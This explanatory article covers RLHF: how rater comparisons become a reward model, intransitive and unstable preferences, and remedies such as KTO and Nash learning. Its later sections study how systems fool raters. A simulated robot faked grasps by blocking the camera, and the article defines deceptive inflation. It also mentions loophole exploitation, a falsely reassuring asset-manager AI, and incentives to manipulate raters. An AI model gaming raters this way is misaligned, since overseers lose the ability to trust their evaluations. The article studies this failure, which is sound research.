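# Human feedback as a ground-truth reward: inconsistent preferences, mistaken raters and proposed remedies

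## How human evaluations become a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's evaluations. People called raters evaluate what a system does, and the system learns to behave in ways that earn good evaluations. Their feedback can be a score, a comparison of two outcomes or a correction. Chatbot developers rely heavily on RLHF, and researchers have also applied it to robots, video games and image generators.

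RLHF grew out of the difficulty of writing a reward function, the rule that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to assign a number to each state or outcome. Writing one is easy for chess, where the rule can simply reward winning. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the rule would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic. They also recall systems that found loopholes in hand-written rules, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. It is often easier to judge a result than to write a rule for judging it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Most people can answer, though few could write a formula for scoring such poems.

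The idea of inferring goals from choices comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference theory. Two research groups independently brought it into reinforcement learning in 2011, and a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues popularised the version that developers use today. That version treats raters' answers as ground truth, much as a chess program treats the result of a game, although raters, unlike game results, can be wrong about many things. How much their mistakes matter depends on how the answers are turned into a reward.

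### States, trajectories and returns

Take a robot that tidies a kitchen. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where each plate is, whether the tap is running. An action is something the robot can do at that moment, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions. As the robot works, one state follows another, and the whole sequence is a trajectory. The reward function R gives each state a number, and the return G is the total over the trajectory. In the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*:

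G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards, except at γ = 1, where all rewards count equally. Suppose a state with a clean counter has a reward of 1, a state in which a plate breaks has a reward of −5, and all other states have a reward of 0. With γ = 1, a trajectory whose last two states have a clean counter has a return of 2, or −3 if a plate breaks along the way. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces.

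Scoring is simpler for a chatbot because the answer to a prompt takes the place of the trajectory, and the whole answer gets one score.

### From comparisons to a trained system

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps. The first is collecting feedback. Developers generate outputs from a base model, typically one trained to predict text from the web, and ask raters to compare them in pairs. Their formula for the feedback is y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the rater, x is the example and ε is random noise. According to Lambert, raters of early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while other interfaces allow ties. Almost everyone then reduces each answer to a chosen output and a rejected one.

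Next, developers fit a reward model, which is a learned predictor of the rater's evaluations. The usual tool is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and links the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A rater should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap affects the result, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give about 0.73.

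To fit the reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, looking for scores that make the raters' known choices likely. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual choice. In the example, a rater who picks A adds about 0.31 to the total and a rater who picks B adds about 1.31. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total over all comparisons, so the choices with the lowest probability under the current scores have the most influence on the adjustment.

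In the last step, the reward model replaces the rater. The system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the system towards outputs that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the base model. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text. They also warn that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on unfamiliar outputs, which training pushes the system to produce. Developers therefore collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle.

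### Where ratings enter training in 2026

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside human ratings. One is software that checks answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that must pass a test. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. The other source is AI graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the graders used to train recent OpenAI models as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that contribute to the reward.

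People are still part of the process. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning in the training corpus and says that a chat may enter training when a user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's documents are less specific about ratings. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes part of the model's better behaviour to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions user interactions and data from vendors and experienced professionals. Neither company's training summary gives the proportion of reward that comes from people. The problems of human feedback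 therefore affect current systems, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much. These problems are not limited to direct ratings, since a grader that imitates human judgements will imitate the mistaken ones too.

### Two world models

A reward model scores outcomes, and some systems use a separate world model to predict which outcome will follow from an action. The world model is an internal representation of the current state of the world and how actions change it. In this model-based form of reinforcement learning, the system runs each candidate plan through its world model, adds up the learned reward along the predicted trajectory, and carries out the plan with the highest expected total.

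Suppose the kitchen robot can carry all the plates in one trip, for a return of 3 if nothing breaks, or make two safe trips, for a return of 2. A breakage subtracts 5 from the return. If the world model puts the chance of a breakage at 10%, the single trip has an expected return of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the robot makes one trip. At 30%, the expected return is 1.5, so it makes two. The robot's choice changes because the prediction changes, while the reward function stays the same. A more accurate world model does not always produce better plans, however. Lambert points out that developers fit such models for predictive accuracy, which is not the same as good control. He sees the same mismatch in RLHF, where developers fit the reward model to classify preferences and then use it to shape behaviour.

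The rater also has a world model. Someone who watches a video of the kitchen sees a clean counter and forms beliefs about what happened off camera, such as whether any plates broke or whether the cloth was clean. Lang and colleagues represent these beliefs as a probability distribution over the trajectories that could have produced what the rater saw, and they assume that the rater compares expected returns under that distribution. The ratings then depend on both the rater's values and the rater's beliefs, and the reward model learns the two mixed together.

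A rater who wrongly believes that a quick rinse sterilises a baby's bottle will rate rinsed bottles highly. The system's world model may correctly predict that the bacteria survive, but the rinsed bottle still gets its high score. The mistake is in the reward function, so improving the system's predictions will not remove it.

### What comparisons can reveal

Under good conditions, comparisons are surprisingly informative. The standard analysis assumes Boltzmann-rational choice: a rater usually picks the better option, with errors that become rarer as the gap in value grows. For trajectories, Lang and colleagues write it as

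P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with returns in place of scores and an added parameter β for the rater's reliability. When two trajectories' returns differ by 1, a rater with β = 5 picks the better one over 99% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 picks it about 52% of the time.

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that if raters choose in this way and see the whole trajectory, then unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant. The argument, as Lang and colleagues give it, is short. Each gap in returns corresponds to exactly one choice probability, so the formula can run backwards:

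G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

If β is 1 and raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's return is about 1 higher than B's. If they prefer B to C 88% of the time, B's return is about 2 higher than C's. Setting C's return to zero then makes B's about 2 and A's about 3. The unknown constant is this choice of zero, and adding the same amount to every return doesn't change which policy is best. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also undetermined, but that doesn't change how policies rank either.

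The reward of each state may remain undetermined. Suppose every trajectory of the kitchen robot starts in the same messy kitchen and ends at the same charging station. With γ = 1, moving some reward from the start state to the end state would not change any return. This does not matter for training, because the best policy depends only on returns.

The result depends heavily on the pattern of the rater's errors. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, because the model infers how far apart they are from how often the rater makes mistakes. The mistakes therefore have to follow the pattern the model assumes. Casper and colleagues give an example where they don't. Actions of type A always look worth 1 to the rater. Actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of examples, but in the other 60% the rater overlooks their value and sees them as worth nothing. A rater who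 always picks what looks better will choose A 60% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit will then put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Yet B is worth more on average, since the value the rater noticed is enough to bring its average to at least 4.

Lang and colleagues concede that real people are not Boltzmann-rational. They call the assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it. This is a fair defence of using the assumption to show how training fails, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to rely on the guarantee.

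### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

The rater's preferences must be coherent, meaning that a single reward function could represent them. In the example above, gaps of 1 and 2 imply that raters prefer A to C about 95% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, or if they prefer C, no assignment of returns fits. The usual justification for a single function is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem. It shows that someone who can rank any two options, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further conditions on gambles (continuity and independence) chooses as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. Lambert argues that essentially none of this holds in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing and sometimes run in circles. That may be too sweeping, as he expects circles only when choices are very complex. Pooling raters makes a single function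 harder to justify. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both among raters and between raters and researchers, and note that current methods treat disagreement as noise.

The rater must also have true beliefs about what the system did and what will result. The theorem meets the first requirement by assuming that the rater sees every state. Actual raters see a transcript, a video or a final answer, and Casper and colleagues add that raters who have all the information but too little time or attention are in much the same position. The rater in the baby's bottle example was wrong about what rinsing does, so seeing every state would not have helped.

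The rater must also be independent of the system's influence. In the expression f(H, x, ε), the output x can change the feedback but not H. Lang and colleagues likewise assume a rater with a fixed reward function and no changing inner state, whose observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions. They set aside the case of an AI asset manager that falsely assures its client of gains. A user who gives a thumbs-up after an hour of conversation with a chatbot does not fit this assumption well. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that a system may have an incentive to manipulate the person who teaches it.

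How serious a failure is depends on whether a rating defines what is good or is evidence of it. Suppose a robot hides broken plates in a cupboard and the rater approves of the kitchen. If the rating defines what is good, the kitchen is good, even though the rater doesn't know about the plates. If the rating is evidence, the approval is a faulty measurement of something the rater cares about, and a better-informed rater would correct it. Kaufmann and colleagues come close to the defining view when they limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective", though they are setting the survey's scope there, not making a philosophical claim. Casper and colleagues take the evidential view and distinguish human approval from what is actually desirable. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick,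 2023) also takes this view, treating a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate representation of human values. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a proxy signal. The defining view is perhaps good enough for a poem, but it is harder to hold in general. Kaufmann and colleagues do not hold it consistently, since they also warn that systems may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, which implies that what is good does not depend only on the rater's judgement.

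## Inconsistent preferences and what a single reward function does to them

Few people have consistent preferences on every question, and psychologists have measured the inconsistencies since the 1960s. Some inconsistencies only slow training, but others give the reward model choices that no set of scores can reproduce.

### What coherence requires

Completeness means that a rater can rank any two options or call them equally good. Being unable to decide is different from calling them equal. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose if the law firm adds a pound to the salary, but if they considered the two careers equally good, the extra pound would make them prefer law. Comparison forms rarely let raters say they can't decide, so whatever they click is recorded as a preference.

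Preferences are transitive if a rater who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. A reward function can represent only transitive preferences, because its scores are numbers. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A has to score higher than C.

Independence requires that a rater who prefers A to B also prefer a one-in-four chance of A to a one-in-four chance of B, as long as the remaining three-quarters is the same in both cases. Training relies on independence when it averages returns over everything a policy might do. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk, reports a violation. When they offered people 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the certain sum. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Let u be the value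 of a sum, with u(0) = 0. Taking the certain sum implies u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000), and taking the 20% gamble implies the reverse.

A rater's preference is stable if they would give the same answer a week later, unless something relevant has changed. Developers may train on a comparison months after a rater made it, which is hard to justify if the preference lasted only a few hours.

Finally, the rater's choice must not depend on how the options are worded. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between the same two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people, but described the outcomes differently to each group. In the first group, 72% chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the second, 78% chose a one-third chance that nobody would die over 400 certain deaths.

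Applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to RLHF requires a substantial assumption, that an option is the same no matter when or how it is presented. The theorem has no separate condition for time or wording because this assumption is already built into it.

### The money-pump argument

The classic argument that people ought to have transitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone owns bicycle C, prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, and will pay a pound for each improvement. The owner pays a dealer a pound to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The owner now has the original bicycle and three pounds less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

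The main objection is that the argument gives more weight to one of the owner's preferences than to the others. The owner would certainly rather have C than have C and three pounds less, but the owner also preferred the result of every swap. These preferences conflict, but the argument doesn't show which of them the owner should give up. A person who sees the dealer's plan can also refuse the first trade and keep the circular preferences, although the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has constructed a money pump that works on people who look ahead.

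Whatever the argument proves about people, the same cycle can occur in training. Suppose developers keep replacing a system with whichever new version raters prefer to the current one. Raters with circular preferences can approve a change from C to B, then to A, then back to C. The developers will have paid for three rounds of training and ended up with the original behaviour.

### Error, inconsistency and disagreement

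Conflicting answers can come from random error, systematic inconsistency in one rater, or disagreement between raters. These causes look the same in a dataset of chosen and rejected outputs.

Random error occurs when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, or when two answers are so close that the rater wavers. The Boltzmann-rational model of choice allows for this, and averaging over more comparisons removes it. An inconsistency is systematic when the rater's answer depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as which output is on the left. Collecting more comparisons in the same format then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken or inconsistent, as when one wants short answers and another wants thorough ones.

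Psychologists have also suggested that a rater may have no preference until someone asks for one. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* argues that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In his earlier experiments with Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They paid more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. For the same reason, RLHF developers might learn different rewards from the same people depending on whether they collect comparisons or scores.

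Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish constructed preferences, which carry some information about what a person cares about, from non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion. They also point out that raters may mean different things by "helpful": one may look for information and another for emotional support. A clearer question would fix this, but asking each rater the same question twice would not reveal it, since both would answer consistently.

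### Three answers in a circle

Suppose raters compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, the same number of times. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C.

| Pair | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 57% |
| B beats C | 80% | 57% |
| A beats C | 40% | 63% |

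The total penalty is lowest when each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 80 + 40 = 120 times, B wins 20 + 80 = 100 times, and C wins 20 + 60 = 80 times. The fitted model matches these totals (57 + 63 = 120 for A), but its prediction for every pair is wrong. It predicts that A beats C 63 times, when A actually wins only 40.

More data would not help, because a million comparisons per pair in the same proportions would produce the same scores. Under the formula, an answer that beats another 80% of the time must score 1.39 higher. If A is 1.39 above B and B is 1.39 above C, A must be 2.77 above C and beat it 94% of the time. To match the raters' 40%, A would have to be 0.41 below C. No set of scores can match all three percentages, and the best fit is poor. Its average penalty per comparison is 0.675, compared with 0.693 for a model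 that gives all three answers the same score and 0.558 for a table that lists the raters' percentages. A larger neural network would do no better if it still produced one number per answer.

A system trained on these scores will learn to give answer A, although raters prefer C to A 60% of the time. Switching to C would be worse, because raters prefer B to C 80% of the time and A to B 80% of the time.

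The scores also depend on which comparisons the developer collects. If raters compare A with C three times as often as the other pairs, all three scores are equal. If they compare A with C even more often, C scores highest. With Boltzmann-rational raters, the mix of pairs would affect only how quickly the scores settle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model depends on the policy that generated its training data, even with unlimited data.

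Disagreement alone could not produce these percentages. In any strict ranking of the three answers, at most two of the claims "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true. For any group of people with strict rankings, the three percentages therefore add up to at most 200%, even with Boltzmann-rational errors. Here they add up to 220%, so if the same group judged all three pairs, some of its members must have been inconsistent in a way that the standard model of error cannot explain.

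A reward model can also misrank options when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The majority ranking is A, B, C, which is transitive. But over 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 148 times and A wins 102, so the reward model gives B the highest score.

### How often raters contradict themselves

The most direct test is to ask people the same question twice. In a study of personalised chatbot answers reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but Boltzmann-rational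 choice does predict fewer reversals when the gap between the answers is wider. A rater who chose a particular answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would make the same choice both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues found larger swings in two public datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the researchers looked at 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A stable preference about a greeting seems unlikely, so this is probably a non-attitude.

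In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were, including three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The percentage could easily change with other requests, since there were only three pairs. Some raters may also have missed that the technical phrases meant the same thing, in which case their ratings differed because of a misunderstanding rather than inconsistent preferences.

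Inconsistency may also skew the results in one direction. In the same dataset, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. But the scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

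People often don't know what swayed them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Wu then tested 50 people comparing chatbot answers. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the next page showed the answer the person had rejected, described it as the one chosen, and asked for a reason. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

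The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a settled preference. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because participants made their original choices before the swaps. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation.

Even people with fixed values can also give different preferences depending on what they think they are judging. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short journeys by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost a point per move and gained one per coin and 50 for reaching its goal. A rater can prefer the journey that collected more points or the one with better decisions, and these can be different journeys. Changing only the wording of the question shifted choices towards one standard or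 the other, though not in every setting. Training the raters had a stronger effect.

There is less evidence of cycles. In 1969, Tversky found them in some people's choices between gambles. These people chose the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart. A series of small steps towards larger prizes could therefore end at a gamble they liked less than the one they started with. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency, so the result is little evidence of how common it is. Testing RLHF raters for cycles would require one person to compare all three pairs among three outputs, but according to Ghafouri and colleagues, the same person rarely judges an output twice in the widely used datasets.

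Researchers have looked for cycles in pooled votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different chatbots. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among weaker chatbots in a set of 33,000 conversations. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds no consistent ranking of all the models it selected from Arena data, although GPT-4 beat each of the others. Different people cast these votes on different questions, so these results could arise even if each person's preferences were consistent.

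Pooling preferences can create a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for differences like these, which affect the ratings but are missing from the reward model's input. They showed that standard preference learning then amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their total pairwise wins. That is why B came top in the 51% example. The chance of a cycle depends on how much raters disagree. With three raters, three answers and every ranking equally likely, it is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chance approaches certainty as the number of answers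 grows, assuming that raters' rankings are random but favour some answers over others. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a single cycle among bad answers counts, and a developer cares mostly about the best ones.

### Treating inconsistency as noise

The simplest response is to assume that errors cancel out, which is largely right for random errors. If 10% of labels flip at random, an 80% preference becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The preferred answer is still ahead, and more comparisons make up for the weaker signal. Wu tested this by randomly swapping labels in a public dataset and training reward models on it. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%.

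Swaps that followed a pattern did more damage than random ones. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate, which changed how the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% after swapping 30% of labels at random. Real raters are unlikely to err this systematically, since people waver on close calls and don't reliably choose the worse answer. But the result confirms that the number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the damage they do.

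The noise assumption also fails in the A-B-C example, because there is no correct set of scores to measure the errors against. A developer can still decide that A, B, C is the true ranking and that the 60% for C over A is a mistake. That may be reasonable, but the data don't establish it.

### Modelling the bias, or changing the rater

A developer who knows what distorts a rating can include it in the reward model. Suppose raters choosing between equally good answers pick the one on the left 60% of the time. The developer can account for this by adding ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the left-hand answer's score minus the right-hand answer's in the Bradley-Terry formula, then dropping the term after fitting to get scores without the position bias. This works because the developer knows which answer was on the left, so it would not correct for a rater's mood or a misreading that nobody recorded.

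Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a more general psychological theory, prospect theory, into training. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. KTO trains on outputs labeled thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparisons. It gives each output an implied reward, based on how much more likely the trained system is than the base model to produce it. It then subtracts a reference point from that reward, passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, and can weight good and bad outputs differently.

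KTO is useful when a developer has thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings but no comparisons, and Lambert presents it for that use. It does not resolve inconsistent preferences, because the implied reward is still one number per output and cannot represent the A-B-C cycle. Giving both A and C a thumbs-up would also hide the conflict between them. KTO draws on prospect theory, which came from experiments on gambles, and whether that theory also describes how people judge text is a separate empirical question.

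Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the opposite approach and change how raters answer to fit the model. Raters' choices came close to the model's predictions when they were shown the quantities it assumes they use, and also when they were trained to follow it. Showing the quantities requires already knowing the true reward function, which outside an experiment is what the feedback is meant to reveal. Training is more practical, but its effect disappeared when raters had to apply what they had learned to a new task, perhaps because of fatigue. Even when the method makes answers more consistent, raters may be following the wrong standard.

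### Doing without a single score

A more radical response is to stop giving each answer a score. A general preference model takes two answers and predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other, so nothing forces its predictions into a single ranking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, do this by giving each answer several coordinates. In the simplest version there are two, and the strength of the preference for (x₁, y₁) over (x₂, y₂) is

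s = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

This number replaces the gap in scores in the usual formula. If A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1.39) and C at (−1, −0.41), the strength is 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which gives probabilities of 80%, 80% and 60%. If every answer has 1 as its second coordinate, the expression reduces to x₁ − x₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhang and colleagues constructed cyclic preferences to test their model, which predicted them almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also tests its model on constructed cycles, made by judging one pair of answers on one criterion, such as honesty, and the next pair on another. These tests show that the models can represent cycles, but not how much that ability matters for modeling real raters' preferences.

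With a cycle there is no best answer, so the system needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues propose looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and call the method Nash learning from human feedback. In their notation, the goal is

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

P is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The formula picks the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. In training, the system and an opponent made by blending its current and original versions both answer a prompt. The preference model's prediction is then used as the reward.

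In the A-B-C example, the solution is to give A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7. Against an opponent that always gives A, this policy wins

3/7 × 50% + 1/7 × 20% + 3/7 × 60% = 50%

of the time. The result is also 50% against B and against C, so no opponent can do better than break even. The system trained on Bradley-Terry scores always gives A and loses to C 60% of the time.

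Munos and colleagues argue that mixing answers suits a divided population. They describe three types of people with conflicting preferences, in nearly equal numbers. A reward model leads to one answer for everyone, and a tiny change in the numbers can switch which answer that is. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and the same change shifts those proportions only slightly. This is an advantage when the disagreement is legitimate. Mixing makes less sense for a single inconsistent rater, who would get C three times in seven despite preferring B to C 80% of the time.

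Nash learning also treats every percentage as accurate. A preference model that can represent any pattern will represent the raters' biases as well as their values. Suppose C's 60% against A comes from a wording effect, and without it C would win only 45%. A would then beat both rivals, and the Nash policy would give A every time instead of 43% of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy always gives the answer that beats all the others, if there is one, and otherwise mixes answers. In the example where A narrowly beats both rivals, Nash learning picks A and a reward model picks B. It isn't obvious that A is the better choice, since B is almost as popular as A and far more popular than C. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to image generators. The case for using it depends on how often raters' real preferences, with errors and biases removed,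 lack a clear winner, and the pooled Chatbot Arena data had one.

### Asking the rater to resolve the conflict

A developer who finds a cycle could show it to the rater and ask which choice to change. This would replace a statistical guess with the judgement of the person who knows most about the preference. A second look would also resolve some conflicts. When researchers at Anthropic compared written proposals and then discussed them in pairs, they found that some of their disagreements came from one person misreading the text. Agreement was higher among the strong preferences they held after discussion.

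However, the rater's reply may be no more reliable than the original choices. Wu's participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, so a rater who sees a cycle might defend whichever answer the screen shows as their earlier choice. Showing all three answers again without the old choices would reduce this risk. Reflection may resolve only some conflicts.

Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose an overseer rewards a system as it learns. Later the system tries something new, and the overseer's reward for it conflicts with the earlier ones. The overseer realises that the new judgement is right, but the system has already learned from the earlier rewards. In principle, the developer could save every action, reward and version of the system, then repeat the training with corrected rewards, but this would be very expensive for a large model.

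The objection is strongest when people reward the system directly. In the usual form of RLHF, the comparisons are stored, so a developer can correct one, refit the reward model and train the system again. Retraining still takes considerable resources, and the developer has to find the conflict first. A cycle among three answers shows up only if raters have compared all three pairs, and raters can't compare an answer at the start if the system first produces it late in training. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions as a check that takes less work. This would measure how unstable the raters' judgments are, but it would miss conflicts that don't involve a repeated question.

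A developer could also resolve conflicts automatically. The forum post *turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* proposes replacing an inconsistent preference with the closest consistent one. The result depends on what "closest" means. In the A-B-C example, reversing any one of the three majorities produces a consistent ranking, so counting reversals leaves three rankings tied: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If reversing a smaller majority counts as a smaller change, the closest ranking is A > B > C, which reverses the 60% majority for C over A, though the rater might have chosen a different ranking.

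## False beliefs about what the AI system did

A rater with perfectly consistent preferences can still give the wrong rating, because people can only judge what they think happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the RLHF method that Christiano and colleagues popularised, describes an early example. Raters watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

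The raters' values were sound. They wanted the robot to hold the object, but from that camera angle a real grasp and a fake one looked the same. Movements that ended in front of the object won more comparisons, so training made them more common without the robot needing a plan to deceive anyone.

### What the rater sees and believes

In Lang and colleagues' model, B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to trajectory s after seeing o, such as a video or a log file. This belief can come from careful reasoning or a hunch, since the main results hold for any set of probabilities.

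The observation return is the average true return under this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

The sum covers every possible trajectory s′, and G is the return according to the rater's own values. Any difference between G_obs and G therefore comes from the rater's beliefs.

Suppose a real grasp has a return of 1, and a fake grasp or a miss has a return of 0. A rater who sees the robot's hand in front of the object is 90% sure that the hand is holding it, so real and fake grasps both have an observation return of 0.9. If the robot tries to grasp the object and succeeds half the time, visibly missing otherwise, its average return is 0.5 and its average observation return is 0.45. If it fakes every grasp, its return is 0 but its observation return is 0.9.

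Ordinary RLHF will teach this robot to fake. Inverting the choice formula recovers G only if the rater saw the full trajectory. Here the rater compared observation returns, so the calculation recovers G_obs instead, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy for expected observation return, J_obs, although the developer wanted the highest expected true return, J. As with other systematic errors, collecting more comparisons would not help.

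Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also concludes that RLHF without safeguards recovers the observation return, unless the developer adequately models the rater's beliefs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

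A rater overestimates a trajectory when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. The two errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The fake grasp has an overestimation error of 0.9, and the real grasp has an underestimation error of 0.1. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of those errors over the trajectories it produces.

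These errors can be used to compare a trained policy with a reference policy, usually one with the best true return. Deceptive inflation, which does not require intent, means that the trained policy has both a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. Faking a grasp is an example.

Overjustification means that the trained policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student reports for the full hour, the advisor gets a more accurate picture of the work, but they have no time left to plan.

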